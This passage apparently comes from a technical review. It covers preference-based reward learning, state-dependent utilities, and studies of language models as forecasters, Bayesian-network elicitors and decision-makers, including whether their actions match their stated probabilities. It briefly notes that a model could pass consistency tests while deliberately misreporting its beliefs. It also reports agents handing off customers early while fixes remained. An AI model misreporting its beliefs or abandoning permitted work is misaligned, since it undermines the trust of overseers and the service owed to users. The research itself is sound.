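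Some newer models give each answer a spread as well as an average reward, to represent disagreement between people. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons can't determine both, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The remedy is to fix two thresholds on the scale and estimate how likely each answer is to exceed them. If an answer's reward follows a bell curve, with an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, its average and standard deviation must both be 1. The standard gamble also sets its scale by fixing two points, but the thresholds here don't involve any risk.

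### What people compare

When people compare short clips of behaviour, the standard method assumes that they judge each clip by its total reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each half the time, but most people would surely prefer the first.

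*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) proposed that people judge clips by regret, meaning how much worse the robot did than it could have done. After the first clip, the robot needs three more steps, so its total cost is 5, the lowest possible, and the regret is 0. After the second, it needs seven more, so the total is 9 and the regret is 4. The regret model puts the difference of 4 into the same formula and predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time. In the paper, the regret model fitted people's actual choices better than the older model did, and the choice of model affected how well the learned rewards worked.

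Adding up rewards also leaves the reward function more ambiguous. If all the clips are the same length, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes none of the model's predictions. But the robot now gets a reward of 1 per step instead of -1, so it should avoid the goal for as long as it can. The regret model rules out this changed reward because it would give wandering away from the goal a lower regret than approaching it, which contradicts people's choices.

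*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if people judge by regret but the program interprets their judgements as sums of rewards. The program then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and treats those numbers as rewards. In the example, it would give 0 to each step towards the goal and −2 to each step away. A robot that picks the highest number at every step will do well in the same building. But if somebody blocks the corridor, the highest numbers will still be along the old route, whereas a robot planning with the true reward of −1 per step would go around the obstacle.

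Comparisons made by a language model have problems too. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions about errors were meant for humans, and proposes treating a language model's choices as free of error. Under that assumption, if even one choice contradicts the others, no reward function fits them all. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes another problem, reward models that reverse their ranking of two answers when the wording changes but the meaning and people's preference don't. Choosing the comparisons adaptively reduces the number of questions needed, but it can't distinguish between reward functions that agree on every possible comparison.

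### Beliefs and utilities in the same choice

A person may also act on false beliefs. If a driver heads for a road that has just closed, a program that assumes the driver knows about the closure may infer that the driver likes dead ends. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which the program's own model of the environment is slightly wrong. The error leads the program to false beliefs about the hidden state, which distort the rewards it learns.

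It would help if choices revealed a person's beliefs as well as their utilities. Savage's theorem seems to promise this with its unique set of probabilities, but only if a prize is worth the same in every state. Otherwise, very different beliefs can lead to the same choices:

| | Probability of state 1 | Probability of state 2 | Utility of the prize in state 1 | Utility of the prize in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
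| First person | 1/2 | 1/2 | u | u |
| Second person | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.75u | 1.5u |

A bet that pays the prize in state 1 is worth 1/2 × u to the first person and 2/3 × 0.75u to the second, which are both 0.5u. A bet on state 2 is also worth 0.5u to both, since 1/3 × 1.5u = 0.5u. The same holds for every prize, so the two people rank all bets identically. In general, an analyst can replace the probabilities p(s) with any others, q(s), that are positive in the same states, and every choice stays the same if the analyst also multiplies the utilities in each state by p(s) / q(s).

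Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that it isn't always clear which prizes have a constant value. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between a bet that pays $1 in the first case and a bet that pays $1 in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to the trader in both cases, the trader must think they are equally likely. But the first bet pays 100 yen and the second pays 200, so if a yen is worth the same in both cases, the trader must think the first case is twice as likely, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The trader's preferences fit both assumptions, and each assumption gives a "unique" set of probabilities. The economist Edi Karni has argued that Savage's probabilities therefore rest on a convention and need not be what the person believes.

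A planner that only has to copy someone's decisions can use either description. The trouble starts when it takes probabilities from one person and utilities from another, as planners often do. Suppose an engineer believes that a machine has a 3% chance of failing. A failure would also cost the engineer a bonus, so extra money would be worth twice as much to them if the machine failed. The engineer will bet as if the chance of failure were

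(0.03 × 2) / (0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × 1) = 0.058

With the factory's threshold of 0.04, the planner would stop a machine that it should leave running. Paying the engineer in lottery tickets doesn't help, since the prize is still worth more if the machine fails. Making the bets smaller doesn't help either, because even a single dollar is worth twice as much if the machine fails.

One remedy is to ask about imaginary probabilities. Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed this in 1983, and Schervish and colleagues proved a similar result. An analyst might say, "Suppose a coin toss decided whether the machine failed. Would you rather have $100 if it failed or $200 if it didn't?" If the engineer is indifferent, money is worth twice as much to them after a failure. The analyst can then halve the odds implied by the engineer's real bets, which brings 5.8% back to 3%. But no coin toss will decide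 whether the machine fails, so the bet can't be paid out, and the analyst has to trust what the engineer says they would choose under beliefs they don't hold.

Another remedy, which Jacques Drèze suggested and Karni developed, uses events that the person can influence. Suppose the engineer can make a failure less likely by working harder. A bonus for keeping the machine running encourages effort, and a payment after a failure discourages it. If a $100 payment discourages effort as much as a $200 bonus encourages it, money is worth twice as much to the engineer after a failure. The method relies on real choices, but the analyst must be able to observe the engineer's effort, and it can't be used for events nobody can influence, such as the weather. It also needs a different theory from Savage's, because Savage's assumes that acts don't change the probabilities.

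Some tests of belief assume no particular utility function, but they can't supply the utilities a planner needs. Often the simplest solution is to ask an expert who has nothing to gain or lose from the event. The oncologists in Amsterdam stated their probabilities directly, with no prize whose value could distort their answers. However, the analyst then has to take the expert's word for what they believe.

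## Can a language model supply a planner's probabilities?

A language model has no financial stake in the events whose probabilities it estimates, and an analyst can ask it 3,000 questions without taking up a year of two oncologists' time. Several groups have now used models in place of experts. They compared the models' probabilities with later events and with published Bayesian networks, and in one case evaluated the decisions a planner made with them.

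### Four ways to get a number

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives its in-house bots a question, some background and a summary of recent news. It prompts the model to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, and then to give a probability as a percentage.

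An analyst can also read the model's token probabilities instead of its words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. After the question "Will this pump fail within a month?", the probability of "Yes" might be 0.3. But that figure is how likely the text is to continue with "Yes", which can differ from how likely the pump is to fail. The difference is worst when the model reasons before answering, because it usually settles on an answer as it reasons and then gives that answer a high probability, even if the evidence was weak.

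Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times, perhaps in different words, and taking the median of the stated numbers or the share of "Yes" answers. This averages out the chance effects of wording but does not remove any error that all the answers share.

Finally, an analyst can ask the model for comparisons, as with the probability wheel. A program then has to turn the answers into numbers, as Druzdzel and van der Gaag's program did for human experts. The studies below used the other three methods.

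If the outcome is known, the Brier score works for a model as it does for a person. Researchers also use three other measures:

- Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and the share that came true, over groups of answers with similar stated probabilities. Larger groups count for more. A model that answers 90% ten times and is right six times has an error of 0.30.
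- AUROC is the chance that a right answer, picked at random, has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. A model that states the same confidence every time has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.
- KL divergence compares a whole distribution with the true one. It is Σ p ln(p / q), where p is the true probability of each outcome and q the estimate. Answering 50% when the truth is 1% gives 0.64, but answering 1% when the truth is 50% gives 1.61, so unwarranted certainty costs more than vagueness.

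### Forecasts against professionals

Forecasting tournaments are a good test because nobody knows the answers when the models give their probabilities. Metaculus ran one from January to April 2026 with 173 bots and 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus compared the professionals, as a team, with the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

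*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the next round along with the earlier ones. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Round | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
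| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in the last row is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), but a sample this size can't rule out a modest lead for either side. In spring, the 95% interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

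These results come from elaborate systems more than from language models alone. According to its maker, the bot that won in spring ran several news searches in parallel, consulted more than one model and combined repeated forecasts. None of Metaculus' own bots, which each gave the simple prompt described above to a single model, reached the top ten that season. Adding more bots did not help. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Cooke had found a similar pattern in large human panels.

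A second comparison supports the same conclusion but has a weaker human benchmark. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, one system ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems with these old forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but the institute acknowledges the same problem. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because both teams answered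 the same questions in the same season.

A planner's questions often differ from these. Journalists cover Tesla's deliveries but not the bearings in one factory's pumps, so the searches that helped the best bots would find little about the bearings. A Bayesian network may also need hundreds of probabilities about combinations of conditions, most of which will never appear in a forecasting question.

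### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Training affects the confidence a model states. Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and sounding sure doesn't lower the reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

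c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward works out at

p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q = p, so the model should state its true chance of being right. The maximum is p², which increases with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules can reward a model more for a wrong answer than for its best one. Suppose the penalty were logarithmic and the model's best answer had a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while giving an answer that is certainly wrong, with a confidence of 0, would earn exactly 0. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues proved that under a rule with a suitable limit, such as the Brier score, the model can't gain by giving a wrong answer in this way.

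They tested the idea on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. To make some answers uncertain, they removed one or both of the paragraphs that held the answer. They then tested the trained models on six other sets of questions, including mathematics and science.

| Method | Right, same kind of question | Calibration error | Right, other questions | Calibration error |
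|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, second model trained to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that claimed to be 100% sure every time would get the scores in the second row, since 63% and 37 points add up to 100. Token probabilities were just as overconfident, but on the original kind of question they separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method, with an AUROC of 0.72. An analyst with past answers to check against could keep their ranking of the answers and correct the probabilities.

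With the Brier penalty, the model lost almost no accuracy, and on the kind of question it had trained on, its calibration error was only 3 points. On other kinds of question, its stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, compared with 46 without the penalty. An error of 21 points is large for a decision like the one about the machine in the first section, where the threshold is 4%. The model was also trained on 20,000 questions with known answers, and a factory with that many recorded outcomes might get equally good probabilities from the observed frequencies.

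*RL-ARC* (2026) later built on the same reward, using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as the figure at the end. Both methods train a model to judge its own answers, so a planner that needs the chance of a breakdown would have to pose it as a question whose answer someone can later mark right or wrong.

### Filling in a Bayesian network

*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the task that the two oncologists had in Amsterdam. The researchers took 80 published networks from medicine, engineering, business and other fields, and kept the graphs but hid the probabilities. Each model received a description of every variable and had to fill in each row of each probability table.

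They either requested the whole row at once, for example 70%, 20% and 10%, or asked about each value separately and rescaled the answers to add up to 1. Answers of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 would become 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Asking separately worked better for seven of the eight models, perhaps because each number in a list influences the ones after it. But rescaling hides the inconsistency in the original answers, which a human elicitor would go back and ask about.

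Nafar and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each completed network and the published one, and compared it with some simple alternatives:

- Token probabilities did worse than random numbers.
- Questions with the variables' names swapped at random, such as the chance of a certain construction time given lung cancer, produced answers hardly better than random ones. So the models were using the content of the real questions.
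- Equal probabilities for every value were the best of the simple alternatives.
- Stated probabilities beat equal ones for all the models that don't reason at length, though for some of them the evidence was weak. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts.

The models had different weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on networks whose probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1 and worst on networks with more uncertainty, which suggests that it was overconfident. GPT-4o did best in medicine and Gemini 1.5 Pro in business. All of them did poorly on a network for predicting dust explosions in factories, where some variables had four or five values. These models are now old, and current ones may do better.

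The most useful result came from combining the models with data. Write qᵢ for the model's probability of value i, cᵢ for the number of recorded cases with that value, and α for the number of cases that the model's opinion should count for. The combined estimate is

pᵢ = (α · qᵢ + cᵢ) / (α + Σ c)

Suppose a language model's estimate of a pump's chance of failing is 6%, and that estimate is given the same weight as 10 recorded pumps. If 3 of 30 recorded pumps failed, the combined estimate is (0.6 + 3) / 40 = 9%. The model's estimate has less effect as more records are added.

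GPT-4o's estimates combined with three sampled cases came closer to the published networks than GPT-4o alone or 30 cases alone. The estimates still helped with 1,000 cases, because unusual combinations of causes rarely appear in the records, but stopped helping at 10,000. The combination also improved predictions on nine real datasets. With only ten training cases, the average score rose from 0.63 to 0.70 for one type of network and from 0.69 to 0.72 for another. With plenty of data, GPT-4o's estimates could make predictions worse, as on a dataset about puffins, where they lowered a perfect score to 0.93.

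The absolute accuracy of the numbers is less clear. A baseline of equal probabilities is easy to beat because it gives every breakdown and every rare disease a 50% chance, and the study did not compare the models with human experts. Published networks can also contain experts' guesses, and a number that matches a guess is not necessarily right. The networks were public, so some of the tables may have been in the models' training text. Nafar and colleagues recommend treating the numbers as first estimates in medicine or industrial safety.

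### Starting points for a prediction formula

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, avoided leaked answers by including private data. They wanted to predict urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. Their data came from 78 people and covered 371 days on which a urine test showed whether the person had an infection. Their predictor was a weighted sum of ten measurements, and they asked language models for a prior on each weight, meaning a distribution of plausible values before seeing any data.

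A model rewrote two parts of the prompt ten times each, and combining the rewrites made 100 versions of the question. Each version produced a best guess and a standard deviation for every weight, and the prior was a mixture of the 100 resulting bell curves. If the answers vary with the wording, the mixture is wide, and the data soon outweigh it.

With this prior, the predictor reached its best accuracy after about 15 labelled days, 220 days earlier in the study than with a standard bell curve centred on zero. For a public dataset on heart disease, however, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly returned that same standard curve, so its prior made no difference. This failure was harmless, whereas a confident wrong prior would have taken data to correct.

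Capstick and colleagues also gave the models the data and asked for predictions directly. This did worse than using the priors on the tasks they tested, and the models followed Bayes' rule only some of the time. It seems better to take the priors from the model and have a program update them.

### Solving a support agent's decisions once

Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, took this division of labour further and moved most of the deciding out of the model too. They studied agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps, such as helping a phone company's customers. An agent normally works out each step afresh from the whole conversation. But although the wording is always new, the same decisions keep coming back, so a planner can solve them in advance. The method has four steps:

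1. Read past conversations into states. Simple rules, such as searches for certain phrases, pick out the few facts that matter: what the problem is, whether it is fixed, whether anything prevents a repair, and which checks remain.
2. Estimate the probability of each outcome and the cost of each move.
3. Solve the resulting Markov decision process for the policy with the lowest expected cost.
4. Run the policy as a controller. If the state determines the next message or action, the controller sends it without calling the model. Everything else goes to the model.

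In the worked example, a customer can't send picture messages. Three faults may be present, alone or together, and each check finds and repairs one of them. The probabilities come from eight past customers, and the aim is to minimize the number of turns the customer has to take.

| Check | Customers with the fault | Turns | Probability per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the customer abroad with roaming off? | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
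| Is airplane mode on? | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Is the phone set to 2G only? | 4 of 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

The solver sorts the checks by probability per turn, highest first, which gives the order in the table. A conversation ends when the customer's last fault is gone. Three customers had only the roaming fault and need one turn each. Four had the 2G fault and need all four turns. The remaining customer had airplane mode on but not the 2G fault, and needs two turns. The total is 3 + 16 + 2 = 21 turns. Swapping the last two checks makes it 22, and the worst order, which puts the travel question last, takes 30. Sorting by probability per turn is certain to be optimal only when there is a single fault to find, but here it picks the best of the six orders.

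The real controller has 14 checks and works on a benchmark in which language models play the customers. Roaming was the problem in 750 of 1,013 training cases, so its probability is 0.74. The solver also used the average number of turns each check took in 229 conversations in which Claude Opus 5.5 solved the customer's problem, such as 1.20 for asking about travel and 2.86 for checking the SIM card. The company's troubleshooting guide sorts the checks into three stages, so the solver ordered them within each stage.

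The plan only works if the states repeat. In 1,721 training conversations there were 18,254 different messages from the agents but only 69 states, and the last 179 conversations added no new states. In later tests, 2 of 965 conversations reached a new state.

Vatsa and Eiers built three versions of the controller, each fixing the most common failure of the previous one, and tested each version on new tasks. The third version raised the number of tasks the open model Qwen3.8-27B solved from 33 of 114 (29%) to 109 (96%). It also cut model calls per conversation by 93%, from 20.9 to 1.5. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 110 tasks alone and 112 with the controller, and the cost of a conversation fell from 49 cents to about one cent.

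### Counted and stated probabilities

Little of the gain in tasks solved came from having good probabilities. On an earlier set of 114 tasks, Qwen solved 31 alone, 102 with the checks in the order the planner computed, 103 with the troubleshooting guide's order, and 97 with a random order. The controller mostly made sure that every check happened. Of the 81 tasks that Qwen failed alone in the final test, 73 ended with it passing the customer to a human while there was still something to try, which the controller blocks.

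Those probabilities came from counting cases in which the true fault was on record, not from a language model. A company can get such cases from its closed tickets, but not for a product it has just launched. Counts also can't be used to distinguish a rare fault from an impossible one. A fault involving private networks (VPNs) never appeared in the training cases, so it got a probability of 0 and its check was placed last. When data are scarce, Vatsa and Eiers suggest starting from a language model's estimates and treating them as a fixed number of past cases, as in Nafar and colleagues' formula.

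They tested stated probabilities in a simulation of a coding agent with 46 states, where every move takes some minutes of work. The true probabilities are known, so they could calculate exactly how many minutes any plan would take on average. Claude Opus 5.5 read a one-page description and estimated the probabilities of each move's outcomes, and a solver then found the best plan for those estimates. Separately, a model chose a move in every state itself, either quickly or after reasoning about what each move would reveal.

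| Who chose the moves | Expected minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Solver with the true probabilities | 29.94 |
| Solver with the model's estimates | 29.94 |
| Model, after reasoning | 32.21 |
| Model, quickly | 32.96 |

Planning with the estimates lost nothing, while the model's own choices cost 8% to 10% more and matched the best plan in only 54% to 59% of the states. The reasoned choices came from an older model, Claude Opus 5, so a newer one might narrow the gap.

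This result is encouraging for stated probabilities, but the test conditions were favorable. One Claude model was estimating "true" probabilities that another had made up when it wrote the simulated world. The equal costs show only that errors in the estimates didn't lead to a worse plan, not that the estimates were accurate. Somebody had also listed the states and moves beforehand, which is much of the work in a real workflow.

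### Where it helps little

Errors in a probability change the plan when they fall near a threshold, as happened in a test on software failures at Mozilla. When an automated test fails, either the latest change broke something or the failure is a random glitch. Ignoring a real fault loses two hours of a developer's time, undoing a harmless change loses one, and asking a person takes a quarter of an hour either way. If b is the probability of a real fault, ignoring the failure loses the least time on average when 2b < 0.25, or b < 0.125. Undoing the change loses the least when 1 − b < 0.25, or b > 0.75.

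When the controller's confidence was high enough to undo changes, it was right in 51 of 71 validation cases (72%), just short of the required 75%. Recalibrating its evidence cut the cost per failure from $16.18 to $14.16. Even then, the controller did no better than rerunning the test once and then asking a person, which requires no probabilities. That rule cost $13.23 per failure, and the $0.93 difference is small enough to be chance.

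The method also helps little when most of the work is writing. For an agent repairing bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, the state determined only 15% to 22% of the steps, compared with 98% of Opus's steps in phone support. The controller solved 19 of 63 attempts and the agent alone solved 14, which is not a significant difference. Stopping at the first passing test also solved 19. On a retail benchmark, the agent alone solved 66 of 80 attempts, and no version of the controller solved more. A company can cheaply check which kind of work it has by running a draft controller over its old conversations and counting the steps that the state would have determined.

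## Do language models act on the beliefs and utilities they report?

If a planner takes probabilities from a language model and calculates the decision itself, the probabilities only need to be accurate. But many companies also let the model make the decision, and ask it for a probability so that somebody can check the choice. This check is only useful if the probability the model reports is related to the choice it makes.

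Suppose a model gives a machine a 3% chance of failing, but stops it anyway, even though the costs put the decision threshold at 4%. There are three separate questions to ask about the 3%:

- Is it accurate? This depends on how often such machines fail, whatever the model then does.
- Does it contain everything the model used? The choice may reflect a detail in the maintenance log that the number leaves out.
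- Does the action follow from it? The model may have misapplied the costs, or given them different weights from the company's.

A model can do well at estimating probabilities and badly at choosing actions. In Vatsa and Eiers's coding simulation, for example, planning with Claude's probabilities gave better results than letting Claude choose the actions.

### Betting against a stated forecast

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models would bet in line with their own forecasts. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a preliminary test, each model had $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that priced heads at 25%. The best bet on heads is all $100 if utility is linear in money, and $33 if utility is the logarithm of money. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got every version of this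 problem right, and most of the others at least chose the right side.

The researchers then used real questions from Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They asked each model for a probability. Separately, they showed it the market's probability, reminded it to bet in line with its beliefs, and asked for a bet. No model bet on the side favoured by its own forecast in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet against their own forecasts more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models would have been closer to the best bet if they had bet nothing.

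The market price is evidence, so a model that had stated 80% could reasonably lower its estimate after seeing a price of 30%. But any compromise between the two is still above 30% and favours betting on "yes". Learning from the price can therefore explain small bets but not bets on the opposite side. Each model mostly chose the same side under both utility functions, so the bets weren't random, but something other than the stated probability guided them.

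In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Most searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but some combinations of model and confidence measure showed no relationship between confidence and searching. When a user told the models that an answer was wrong, they were only moderately more likely to stand by it if they were confident in it.

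Better-calibrated models were only slightly more consistent. Across the experiments, the correlation between a model's calibration and its consistency averaged 0.17, compared with 0.51 between its task performance and its consistency. Both figures are rough because there were only seven models.

Penalties for wrong answers expose a similar gap. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models mostly kept answering when penalties were high, and lost far more than they would have by abstaining whenever their stated confidence was too low. However, confidence and action are sometimes related. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models state their confidence in an answer and then decide whether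 to give it to a user. Their stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

### Two tests that assume no utility function

A betting test assumes that the model adopts the utility function in the prompt, but a model that turns down a good bet may just be avoiding risk. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests that don't require the analyst to know or assume a particular utility function. The analyst needs a set of cases with known outcomes, and for each case asks the model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another.

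The first test checks whether the stated probability contains all the information about the outcome that the model used in its decisions. If it does, then among patients to whom the model gives a 30% chance of heart disease, those it diagnoses with the disease should have it no more often than those it doesn't. If 40% of the diagnosed patients have the disease and only 20% of the others do, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability doesn't. A model can pass even if the 30% is inaccurate, for example if the true rate is 10% in both groups.

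The second test checks whether the model's choices shift systematically as its stated probability rises. With two actions this is simple, because the model should choose "ill" at least as often at 60% as at 20%. Yamin and colleagues also let the models defer, so they needed a more general condition. Write q_a(p) for how often the model takes action a when it states a probability p, and d_a for how much better that action is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Then the average

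Σ_a q_a(p) · d_a

must not fall as p rises. Suppose d is 1 for diagnosing the illness, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling the illness out. If a model takes these actions 10%, 30% and 60% of the time when it states 20%, the average is 0.25. If it takes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time when it states 60%, the average is 0.65, so the model passes. The analyst doesn't know the real values of d, so a program searches for any values under which the average never falls. If there are none, no utility function can explain the choices.

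Neither test is enough alone. For example, a model that states random numbers and takes random actions passes the first. But Yamin and colleagues proved that if a model passes both, it behaves like some nearly rational decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities. "Nearly rational" includes people who make random mistakes but make worse ones less often, and people who are reluctant to depart from a habit. Passing both tests still doesn't prove that the model holds the belief, and a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

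A model can also fail these tests when it reports its probabilities sincerely. If it rounds 27% and 33% to 30% and diagnoses only the second patient, its decision uses information that the rounding removed. The tests also assume that a given mistake is equally bad for every patient. A model that treats a missed diagnosis as worse in a young patient, and misjudges how age affects the probability of disease, can fail the first test.

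### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested four models on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in small children. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from patient records, and the fever and crying cases came from Bayesian networks built by a pediatrician. Every model failed the first test on every task. To measure how badly they failed, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, then added the model's decision and calculated how much the squared error fell. The error would not have fallen if the stated probability had already contained all the information the decision gave about the patient's condition.

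| Model | Average fall in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |

The stronger models' probabilities left out fairly little on average, but the amount varied by task. On heart disease, adding DeepSeek-R1's decisions reduced the error by 22.4%, more than adding Llama's did. On fever cases the reduction for DeepSeek was 1.5%, so an analyst who had checked it only on those would have trusted its heart disease probabilities too much.

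The models did better on the second test. Their choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task, and in six more the results were consistent with choices never moving the wrong way. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed.

The models' reported probabilities were also inconsistent with each other, even when no decision was involved. If half of all patients exercise, and a model gives a 10% chance of diabetes to those who do and 30% to those who don't, it should give 20% to a patient whose exercise habits aren't specified. All four models typically broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical predictor did, and none of the four was consistently the best. Doing well on tests that compare a model's reported beliefs with its actions therefore doesn't guarantee consistent probabilities, which a planner needs to combine them in a network.

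### One belief behind sixteen answers

A single stated probability may be a noisy measurement of whatever guides a model's choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore inferred a model's belief from many of its answers and checked whether that belief predicted its other answers. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, which player is the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

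Each model gave 16 answers per case. Three were about the probability, as a number, a range or a rating. The other 13 were decisions, of which one was a plain question and the rest came with instructions in three different forms. For example, these three instructions are equivalent for someone who is indifferent to risk:

- Act if the probability is above 5%.
- Act so as to minimize costs, if a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm.
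- Accept a bet that wins 19 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that the chance of acting depends on it through

ln[P(act) / P(not act)] = α + β · ln[z / (1 − z)]

where β is positive and the analyst fits α and β separately for each kind of decision. The higher β is, the more sharply the model switches from not acting to acting as z rises. If one number really lies behind all the answers, an analyst can infer z from the three probability answers and predict the 13 decisions, or the reverse.

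For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. They remained accurate for kinds of instruction, and even whole domains, that the analyst had not used to fit the formula. Using the plain numerical answer alone retained over 90% of the predictive performance above chance for these models. The predictions were much worse for weak models.

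The form of the instruction systematically affected weaker models, which often needed a higher probability before acting when a decision was presented as a bet than when the same decision was described in terms of costs. This might be risk aversion rather than a mistake, but it would still surprise a company that had tested a model with costs and then described its decisions as bets. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined in this way, largely lacked such effects and acted close to the threshold in the instructions.

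These results look much better than Pal's, partly because the models are newer. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis also uses an easier standard. A model that is told to act above 5% but always acts only above 15% is perfectly predictable, even though it doesn't follow the instruction. Pal and colleagues would count some of its choices as inconsistent. The result for GPT-5.6 Terra is more reassuring than the high prediction scores because it concerns whether the model follows the instruction.

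Some of the apparent inconsistency may also come from asking for the belief and the action in separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for several probabilities after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the rounds. Two conversations with the same model can therefore reach different beliefs, and each can lead to a sensible action. A company that wants a probability to explain a particular decision should ask for it after the reasoning that led to that decision.

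### When the stakes change the probability

Some organisations can't use the strongest models because their data must stay on their own computers or each call has to be cheap. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They took 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and equipment failure.

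One case was a 27-year-old student who had no scholarship and had passed none of nine first-year courses. Each model first estimated the chance that the student would drop out, with no mention of any decision, and the researchers averaged five answers. In a new conversation, the model received the same facts and the costs, and had to state a probability again and choose whether to intervene. Unnecessary support cost 100, and failing to help a student who then dropped out cost 1,000, so intervening had the lower expected cost if the chance of dropping out was above a threshold of 100 / 1,100 = 9.1%. The researchers varied the costs to give five thresholds between 9% and 91%, and described each problem in eight ways, such as an insurance policy, a trade or a sure payment.

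One of the two errors this design separates is choosing an action that contradicts the probability given in the same answer. When the models had to answer directly, each made this error in between a quarter and a half of its decisions, whereas tossing a coin would produce it half the time. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

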